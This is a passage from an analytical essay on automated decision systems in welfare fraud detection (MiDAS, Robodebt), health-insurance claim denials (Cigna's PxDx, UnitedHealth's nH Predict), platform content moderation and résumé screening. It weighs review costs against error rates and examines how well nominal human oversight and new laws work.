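Evidence from Michigan also covers people who did not appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8% of the fraud findings that were appealed were upheld. The auditor also found that poor notices had kept people from appealing in time. The 92% failure rate on appeal is almost the same as the 93% in the later review, which did not depend on anyone appealing. The two figures may not cover the same mix of cases,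 but they suggest that the agency had wrongly accused people who did not appeal about as often as those who did. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

### The officials' case

Both agencies had a real problem to solve. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported a state audit's estimate that mistakes and fraud had cost Michigan $260 million while the agency struggled with the flood of claims in the Great Recession. More than half of the cases with staff involvement stood after re-examination. In Australia, people with irregular hours found it hard to report their earnings correctly, so some overpayments were inevitable. With 230,000 mismatches a year left unread, some people kept money they weren't entitled to, while others whose files were reviewed had to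 pay it back.

Writing to the recipient first was also reasonable, because someone with a payslip can clear up a mismatch faster than an officer can. The problem was that the Australian department treated a failure to reply as confirmation of the debt. It could instead have contacted employers when recipients did not reply, starting with the largest apparent debts, and not pursued the rest. Some overpayments would have gone unrecovered, but the Royal Commission notes that nobody knows how many of the debts were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

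The department's own forecast also did not support the claim that staff checks were unaffordable. Cabinet approved the scheme on an estimate of A$1.1 billion in gross savings from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each. Savings of that size would have left money to pay people to ring employers, and there was little reason to run the scheme if the estimate was badly wrong.

### Weighing the burden against the error

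American constitutional law has a test for this kind of trade-off. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the government must offer a hearing before it stops someone's disability benefits. It weighed three things:

1. what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

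The Court accepted that volume matters under the third factor. It ruled that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, partly because disability decisions rest largely on doctors' reports and anyone who won would receive back pay. But it also said that cost alone does not decide whether a hearing must come first.

MiDAS does badly on this test. The claimants had recently been out of work and stood to lose thousands of dollars and be labelled as frauds. The risk of error was about 93%. The obvious safeguard was for an employee to contact the claimant and the employer before making a finding. If that had cost $200 a case, checking 20,000 automatic findings would have cost $4 million, less than a tenth of the price of the software. Under the cost test set out earlier, a $200 check by an employee who notices only half of the errors is worthwhile if a false finding does more than about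 $430 of harm. US law does not apply to Robodebt, but the same weighing counts against it, because staff already knew how to carry out the safeguard.

The test is only as reliable as the error rate used in it. In *Mathews*, the two sides argued over reversal rates that ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of certain appealed decisions. The lower figure counts every decision that was not appealed as correct. The Court was wary of both and remarked that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well. An agency that is free to choose the lower figure can make almost any procedure look safe, as the 0.1% for Robodebt shows. It could get a better estimate by drawing a few hundred debts at random, whether or not the recipients had complained, and asking the employers what they paid and when.

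## Health insurance claims denied in batches

Unlike the welfare agencies, American health insurers often cannot take their staff out of the decision altogether, because many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, kept its doctors in the process but gave them very little to do.

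### From mismatch to signature

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica described Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. When a bill arrived, software checked its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. Mismatches went in batches to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signed the denials electronically. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said the directors did not open patients' files.

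In the usual procedure, a nurse screens the claim and then a medical director reviews it. Former executives said this can cost a few hundred dollars per denial, about as much as many of the tests. Alan Muney, who led the team behind PxDx, said Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay small bills than to review them. So the duty to involve a doctor in denials had protected patients with small bills, even though no doctor looked at their claims.

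In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying every claim for the test without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing them all would have cost about $3.6 million, so the plan would save money only if nobody read the files. Cigna added the test. The extra work for doctors came from its decision to refuse claims it used to pay, not from a rise in the number of claims.

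### Where the 1.2 seconds comes from

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. The counts per doctor come from monthly scorecards, which listed the number of cases each medical director had handled in a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors said the cases in that column were all denials, and the company did not answer detailed questions about them. ProPublica also attributes the average time to company documents, but doesn't explain how Cigna measured it. Cigna calls the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their case, but gives no other figure there.

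The scorecards are damaging even without the 1.2-second figure. They show that one director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours every weekday would have had about ten seconds for each claim.

Reviewing each of the 300,000 claims for two minutes would have taken about 30 full-time doctors, and ten minutes each would have taken about 150. That is a lot of doctors to hire, but Cigna covers or administers plans for 18 million people. Muney objected on grounds of cost, saying that hiring many more medical directors would be inefficient and make medicine more expensive.

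### Cigna's reply

Cigna said in response to the report that PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 common, low-cost tests and treatments, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, that the company covers only for specific diagnoses. According to its statement, the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, and its denials are less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. Cigna also said that the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and that most patients pay nothing extra, because providers in its network should not bill them for a refused item. The provider can resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.

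In the statement, Cigna also says that the software only sorts codes and involves no algorithm or AI, and that Medicare and other insurers use similar processes. It says that medical directors review the mismatches and will discuss them with the treating physician. It also says that savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans, and that directors have no incentive to deny claims. In court, Cigna added that its directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

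Cigna's figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims checked, the software checked about five million claims in two months. But a high approval rate doesn't show that the denials were right, and at that pace "less than 1%" would still come to about 1.8 million denials a year. ProPublica also disputes the comparison with Medicare. It reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds.

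Cigna's best point is that the patient has already had the test when the claim is denied, so a refund can repair most of the harm from a wrong denial. Its point about network providers is weaker, because if the patient does not pay for the error, the doctor or laboratory does.

Cigna denied a claim for a vitamin D test from Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, leaving him with a $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. The test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency, and it showed that he did. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* criticizes the report for leaving out crucial clinical details. One patient's story can't establish an error rate, but it shows that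 a doctor who consults the records can still repeat the software's mistake by applying the same rule.

### Five appeals in a hundred

Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Former employees said the company knew that many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it. At a 5% appeal rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000. Even if every appeal succeeded, Cigna would overturn only 5% of the denials.

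Cigna says its directors can and would reverse a denial when they receive evidence that the test was necessary, but how often appeals succeed is not public.

The cost test from earlier can estimate the error rate that would justify opening the files. Suppose a doctor costs $150 an hour, spends ten minutes on each file and notices half of the wrong denials, and that each wrong denial does $350 of harm. Reading the files is then worthwhile if more than one denial in seven is wrong. Independent doctors could estimate the actual rate by checking a random sample.

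### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of the case go ahead. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to the money. He also dismissed the remaining claims of three of the six patients because Cigna had produced evidence that it never used PxDx on their bills, and they had produced no evidence that it did.

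The judge allowed the complaint about the lack of review by a doctor to proceed. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system to issue the denials. The judge held that this wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as unnecessary. He wrote that, at 1.2 seconds a claim, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

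At this stage a judge mostly takes the patients' allegations as true, so this was not a finding that Cigna's doctors behaved as described. Cigna denies the allegations. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients' request to represent a wider class of people, with written argument on it running until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

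### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, is about decisions that are much harder to undo. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans. These plans can pay for nursing home care or for therapy after a hospital stay. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much of this care a patient will need.

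The families of two patients who had died brought the case in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). They also say that the tool overrides physicians' decisions and that families had to pay for necessary care themselves, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Zachary (2026) reports in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* that they allege patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. On social media this has become an AI "with a 90% error rate". In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, Potter (2026) describes coming across that version in September. Even if the alleged rate is accurate, it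 covers only the denials that people contested.

In its defence, UnitedHealth told reporters when the case began that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It called the tool a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and said its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In 2026 it also tried to add a "filed-rate" defence, based on the rule that courts should not award damages that would undo a price approved by a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objects that the deadline for adding this defence had passed more than a year earlier.

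No court has decided which account is right. If UnitedHealth's account is right, its records should show staff departing from the estimate when a patient's condition calls for it. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted six of the families' seven requests for documents in whole or in part, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's. The documents include records of whether the tool was designed to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

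The argument from volume is far weaker for nursing-home stays than for vitamin D tests. An insurer handles fewer stays than blood tests, and each stay costs far more than paying someone to read the file. A patient who goes home too early because the insurer stopped paying may also suffer harm that a later refund can't repair.

### When a required reviewer makes things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, since they defer to the software too readily or overrule it in the wrong cases. He also argues that the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software it could not otherwise defend and blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

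Green was writing about governments, but his second objection fits PxDx closely. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried a medical director's signature, which would lead most patients to think a doctor had considered their case. Cigna then relied on its directors' role to argue that it had obeyed the rules. PxDx is weaker evidence for the first objection. According to ProPublica, the doctors never had the file or the time, so we can't judge from this case how well they would have done with both.

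The rule had, however, kept small claims out of dispute for years by making denials expensive, and it failed only when Cigna found a way to get the signature without the review. The patients also still have a case because of the rule, since their surviving legal claims depend on a promise or a legal duty that a professional would decide. This judge did not accept the signature as proof of review, and a requirement for human review legitimises a bad system only if courts and regulators accept that proof.

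Green proposes that agencies show, before they adopt a system, that using software is appropriate and that the planned oversight works in practice, and then submit that evidence to public review. Cigna could have checked the oversight of PxDx with a seeded test, putting 100 plainly wrong denials into the batches and counting how many its directors stopped.

### What the newer laws ask for

When Cigna ran PxDx in California, state law already required a physician or other professional to decide. Under the state's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment. It applies to AI, algorithms and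 "other software tools", so it would not matter that Cigna (2025) says PxDx is not an algorithm.

Other states have chosen different wording:

- Texas, since September 2025, has barred automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", and its insurance commissioner can inspect how companies use them.
- Maryland, since October 2025, has had rules similar to California's.
- Nebraska, since January 2026, has said that AI may not be the sole basis for a denial. An insurer could claim to meet this rule with very little human involvement.
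- Arizona, since July 2026, has required a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Arizona's law comes closest to requiring judgement, and California's is clearest about what the reviewer has to consider. But none of the five laws sets a minimum time per case or requires insurers to report how often their doctors overrule the software. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would break the law in Arizona or California, but a regulator would only find out by investigating.

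These laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, like those in the nH Predict case, and plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Since 2024, Medicare's own rule has required insurers to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

The judge in the Cigna case acknowledged that human review costs money. He reasoned that Californians can no longer choose a cheaper policy that lets something other than a health professional decide what is medically necessary. If people are paying for a doctor's judgement through their premiums, regulators have good reason to check that they get it. A minimum review time would be easy to evade, since a doctor can leave a file open and do something else. Insurers would find it harder to explain away the number of denials each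 doctor signs, which Cigna was already counting every month.

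## Content moderation on large platforms

Content moderation means deciding which posts, pictures, videos and comments break a platform's rules, and what to do about them. The numbers are far larger than in health insurance. Cigna's doctors signed about 150,000 PxDx denials a month. By the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's count, Facebook was taking down about 615,000 items every half hour, and YouTube about 271,000 videos, channels and comments. Douek's figures, from a talk described in Techdirt's *The Scale Of Content Moderation Is Unfathomable*, exclude decisions to leave something up.

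### From upload to appeal

Nearly all platforms publish posts first and remove them later, whereas a newspaper editor reads a letter before printing it. Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, calls the platforms' approach "publish-then-filter". In practice, only software is fast enough to stop a post before anyone sees it.

The software first compares an upload with files that people have already judged. It reduces each banned image or video to a short string of data called a hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it is easy to evade. A perceptual hash records features such as shapes and corners, and stays similar when someone crops the picture or adds a watermark. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) describes the hardest test of this method, in March 2019, after a terrorist live-streamed his attack on a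 mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the first 24 hours, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of these copies automatically, but about 300,000 got through. It also added hashes of some 800 versions to a database it shares with other companies. No review team could have worked that fast, and the copies hardly needed separate judgements.

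Matching can't recognise anything new, so platforms also use a classifier, a statistical model that has learned from posts labelled by people and estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. Older filters looked for listed words, and could block "association" because it starts with "ass". Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now do part of the classification.

The platform can then remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a person. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decides which posts go without human review based partly on how serious the threat looks and how many people are likely to see the post, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). Meta would not say how many user reports go unread. When a post does reach a reviewer, often a contractor, the decision may take only seconds, and the reviewer usually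 sees the post without its context. The user can appeal the decision.

Platforms have good reason not to act on every automated flag. Gillespie cites a nudity detector that found 94% of nude images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. If 1% of a million images are nudes, the detector flags 9,400 of them along with 49,500 other images, so only 16% of the images it flags are nudes.

### What the platforms count

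The first two rows of this table come from Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, as it stood in March 2025. The other two come from Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) and cover notices, which are reports from people in the EU that something is illegal.

| | Total | Software's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos removed in one quarter | 9.46 million | 9.13 million first flagged | 97% |
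| YouTube comments removed in that quarter | 1.253 billion | 1.249 billion first flagged | 99.7% |
| EU notices about YouTube, first half of 2025 | 741,820 | 221,631 handled with no human | 30% |
| EU notices about Google Maps, first half of 2025 | 935,387 | 616,632 handled with no human | 66% |

The 97% covers videos that software found, and we can't tell from it how many of them a person looked at before YouTube removed them. In 2016, Facebook's software began to report more offensive photos than its users did. It sent those photos to people for review, but some journalists thought it was deleting them.

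The notices show whether a person or software made the decision. All but 4,562 of the notices about Google Maps alleged defamation, so software on its own must have handled at least 612,000 defamation complaints. Whether a statement is defamatory often depends on whether it is true, which is hard to establish from the text of a post.

Speed is a better argument than volume for using software. About 55% of the videos YouTube removed that quarter had no views, and a reviewer who reached them the next day might have been too late to remove them before anyone watched.

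According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Facebook and Instagram carry hundreds of billions of items of content a quarter, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. Meta calls this "enforcement precision", but it divided its mistakes by everything people posted, not by what it removed. A platform that removed one post in 500 and was wrong about half of those removals would also have a rate of 0.1%. If people posted 200 billion items in a quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. The true number may be far smaller, but a rate below 0.1% of all posts doesn't rule out a high error rate among the posts Meta took down.

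### When the moderators went home

In March 2020 the pandemic forced platforms to operate with far fewer human reviewers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's two options. It could remove only as much as the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave harmful videos up, or it could let software remove many videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose the second, and deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

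| YouTube in 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal counts come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the appeal counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, which gives 5.6 million removals for the first quarter. YouTube's statement that removals "more than doubled" fits the lower first-quarter figure, but removals roughly doubled by either figure.

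The 161,000 reinstated videos were only 1.4% of YouTube's removals that quarter, but creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the number of harmless videos taken down was probably much higher. YouTube says its reviewers normally clear millions of videos flagged by software every quarter. When most of that checking stopped, removals rose by five to six million. Some of the extra videos must have broken the rules, but the rise is about as large as one would expect if software had deleted many videos that a person would have cleared.

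YouTube also reduced the harm from its mistakes. It normally terminates a channel after three strikes within 90 days, so it stopped issuing strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident they broke the rules, and it put extra staff on appeals. These were sensible precautions, but creators have less reason to appeal a removal that carries no strike, so withholding strikes may have made the appeal figures look better.

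Facebook relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, said that the company acted on fewer of these posts because it had fewer reviewers. The number fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. On Instagram it fell from 1.3 million to 275,000. Over the same period, the number of hate speech items Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, after it had improved its software for that category.

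Facebook could not always offer appeals. Users could still say they disagreed with a removal, and Facebook reviewed many of these objections, but it warned users that it probably wouldn't review their posts again. That quarter, it restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate, apparently without processing any appeals in either category. Counting only appeals would have made those removals look almost entirely correct.

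### What the comparison leaves open

Too much else changed between the two quarters to treat the differences as the effect of removing people. Facebook had acted on 5 million self-harm posts in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the fall in that number came before the first full quarter without its usual staff. It was also expanding its hate-speech software into more languages. YouTube lowered its standard of accuracy, so its figures reflect that decision as well as the loss of reviewers. People stuck at home may also have posted different things.

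The counts also record what the platforms did, not how much harmful material was there. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), Facebook estimated that self-harm content made up less than 0.05% of views that spring. That is reassuring about the overall level, but the share could have doubled and still been below 0.05%. Facebook stopped making these estimates for violent posts and nudity because it prioritized removing content. It therefore had the least information about what it was missing when the changes to its system were greatest.

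A platform could use an ordinary month to test how taking people out of review affects the quality of decisions. It could randomly assign half of the flagged posts to software alone and the other half to people, then have a second group of reviewers judge a sample from each half without knowing whether software or a person had made the decision.

### Meta's reviewers and language models

Six years later, Meta is replacing reviewers by choice. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move moderation to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied them. Meta said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000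 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They also stopped a hijacked account by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look innocent to a reviewer. Meta said it would deploy each system only once it consistently did better than current methods. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

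In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all Meta's requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The share was to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The Financial Times's sources said this would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denies that cost is the motive and says the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people while finding 10% more violations.

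Meta's older software had set these cases aside for a person, and Meta had been paying people to read them. Volume therefore can't be the whole reason for taking the cases away from reviewers, and the argument for doing so rests on accuracy or money.

Meta's accuracy figures would be a strong argument if they held up, but they are averages. Suppose nine-tenths of the reviewers' mistakes are in major languages, where the models make a quarter fewer, and the rest are in languages where the models make almost twice as many. Total mistakes would still fall by 13%. The comparison also depends on how much time the reviewers had and who decided which answers were mistakes.

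Insiders described problems of this kind to the Financial Times, saying that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts and that Meta lacked good measures of their performance, which Meta rejects. In November, staff told the Guardian that the models struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find it harder than before to get a mistake corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Meta replied by repeating its test results and pointing out that users can appeal. Neither Meta nor the anonymous employees, whose colleagues are losing their jobs, are neutral witnesses, and outsiders can't check either account without the test data.

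The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for that data in March. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), they welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and of reviewers seeing less horrific material. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language, and urge Meta to publish results for different cultures and conflict zones.

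Two further changes could make errors harder to see. The language models were trained partly on reviewers' past decisions, and fewer reviewers will produce fewer new decisions for training. Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, its estimate of how much rule-breaking content people see. That estimate already depends on who does the labelling. In late 2025 the figure for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. If similar models both moderate posts and measure prevalence, the measurement may miss the same violations that moderation missed.

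Meta has also automated decisions about its own products. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) describes a plan to automate up to 90% of the reviews that check new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits them, but internal documents showed it was also considering automation for youth risk and AI safety. The argument from volume is weak here because Meta decides how many features to launch, and because one change can affect billions of people, so an hour of a reviewer's time costs almost nothing per user.

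### Does size settle the matter?

Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft, questions whether the size of platforms justifies automating moderation. His later article *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* says it isn't clear we should automate moderation even if we could do it effectively, although the enormity of platforms makes AI seem desirable, even inevitable. In the 2018 essay he explains that moderation decisions are judgements of value and offence, which often have no right answer except within a community that has argued over its own standards. A model can apply a rule very consistently even if the people subject to that rule never accepted it.

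Facebook's size was also partly a choice. In 2009, 150 of its 850 employees worked on moderation, and the company then grew far beyond what such a team could handle. Heer makes the same point about Meta today, arguing that its decisions in pursuit of growth created both the volume and many of the opportunities for abuse.

A critic of Gillespie can start from his own description of human review. A contractor who has seconds to judge a post from another culture, without its context, isn't exercising the kind of judgement Gillespie wants to protect. The work can also traumatise the people who do it. And nobody needs to debate community standards before blocking the 500th copy of the Christchurch video. These are good arguments for matching, and for using language models instead of rushed contractors, but weaker arguments for having a few companies apply one set of rules to billions of people.

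Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, thinks that moderation on large platforms will disappoint people whoever does it. He calculates in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* that a platform receiving 350 million photos a day would still make 350,000 mistakes a day if it were right 99.9% of the time, and a journalist could always find some of them. He also doubts that a figure like 99.9% means much, because people disagree about the right answers. When he gave eight cases to a conference of moderation specialists, they were not unanimous on any of them.

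The large number of mistakes in Masnick's example is less damning than it looks, because each photo has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake as it would on a tiny site, and a larger company has more money to spend on reducing that chance. A Techdirt reader compared this spending to the cost of safety in a car, which manufacturers include in the price. Masnick accepts that companies can do better and does not want them to give up. His stronger point is that more money won't remove disagreement about moderation decisions. This applies equally to human reviewers and software, so it gives no reason to prefer software.

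Douek argues from the same numbers that, since mistakes are certain, people should judge a moderation system by its error rates and by which kind of error it tends to make, instead of by individual posts. Case-by-case review can't handle the volume. In her half hour, Facebook removed 615,417 items, while the Oversight Board would have received 48 petitions, or about one for every 12,800 removals.

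An error rate treats all errors alike. Gillespie contrasts the occasional baby photo that software marks as pornography with software that systematically misreads black skin. Both could add the same amount to the error rate, but the second is an injustice to a whole group. A rate also doesn't explain why errors happen, while examining a single case can. Terry Carney found the fault in hundreds of thousands of Robodebt debts through one appeal. Douek's approach can meet much of this objection if platforms publish rates for separate groups and languages, and treat a revealing case as a reason to look for others like it. They would still need people to judge which decisions were errors, and those people will sometimes disagree, as Masnick's specialists did.

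### What the Digital Services Act keeps for people

Civil-liberties groups have had to adjust their demands. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By July 2026 it had changed its position on whether it should be temporary, as shown by the title of a post by York and McSherry (2026), *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

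The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, also allows software to make the first decision, but it requires human involvement when a user complains. Users whose posts are removed have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so these complaints can reveal misses as well as false positives, unlike appeals against a declined payment or a welfare debt.

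This protects only people who complain, and fewer than 3% did on YouTube in 2020. A platform could also try to satisfy the wording as Cigna did, by having an employee approve the software's answers in bulk.

For everyone else the Act relies on disclosure. Except for bulk spam, platforms must explain each removal to the user and say whether software was involved. They also send these explanations to a public database. They must report how accurate their automated systems are and how often they may be wrong, and the largest platforms must break this down by official EU language. The breakdown would reveal poor results in Maltese or Estonian that an overall average hides, but it wouldn't cover Burmese or Swahili, which are not official EU languages.

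The usefulness of a reported error rate depends on how it was calculated. As with Robodebt, dividing successful appeals by all decisions gives a misleadingly low figure. For YouTube in the spring of 2020, that figure was 1.4%, although half of all appeals succeeded.

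## Job applications screened by software

Employers receive so many job applications partly because of software. Candidates can apply with one click on job sites that store their details, and a chatbot can write a tailored cover letter in seconds. Employers buy screening software to cope, and candidates who expect it to reject them apply for more jobs.

### How the volume grows

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites industry research finding that the average corporate opening attracted 100 applications in 2010 and 200 in 2020. In June 2025 The New York Times reported that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier.

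An invented example shows why candidates can't easily stop sending so many applications. Suppose 1,000 equally good candidates compete for 100 jobs and each sends 20 applications. Each job attracts 200 applications, and each candidate has about a 10% chance of being hired. If AI makes applying so easy that everyone applies for all 100 jobs, each job attracts 1,000 applications and each candidate's chance is still 10%. But someone who still sends only 20 has about a 2% chance. Employers have five times as many applications to read from the same 1,000 people.

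Applications also tell employers less when AI writes them. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference does not depend on the candidate's quality, which gives candidates a reason to find out which model's writing an employer's software rates highest. The loop began before chatbots. Applications doubled in the decade before ChatGPT, and in a 2021 survey cited by Li and colleagues, 94% of employers in the US, UK and Germany already used automated tools to filter or rank candidates.

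Many jobs still attract few enough applications for people to review them all. In one study of hiring for software engineers, recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. At that pace, 200 résumés would take about an hour and three-quarters. Spending two minutes on each would take less than seven hours and cost about $167 at $25 an hour, a small expense for filling a professional job. Reviewing 1,000 applications this way would cost about $833. An employer could also reduce the number of applications by asking for a short piece of work with each one, though this would put off some good candidates who are short of time.

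### From application to shortlist

The screening often starts with knock-out questions, such as whether the candidate has a required licence. A wrong answer ends the application. As with a bank's blocking rules, people write the questions in advance and the software applies them to everyone.

The software may then compare each remaining résumé with the job description, or with the records of people the employer hired before, and produce a score or a ranking. A recruiter usually starts at the top. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the questions eliminate 300 and the software ranks the other 700. The recruiter reads the top 50, invites ten to an interview and hires one. When the recruiter closes the vacancy, the system emails a rejection to everyone else. No person considered the 650 applicants ranked below the top 50, although the software did not formally reject them.

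This makes employers' own accounts hard to interpret. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. An employer could honestly say this about the 650, since a person closed the vacancy. Li and colleagues note that algorithms rarely make the final hiring decision, but the large American company they studied rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, so the first screening decided the outcome for most of them.

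### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over forty, sued the personnel-software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its AI recommendations discriminate by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over forty say they too applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. The main question in the case is whether the recommendations have a disparate impact, meaning that they screen out a protected group more often, whether or not anyone intended it.

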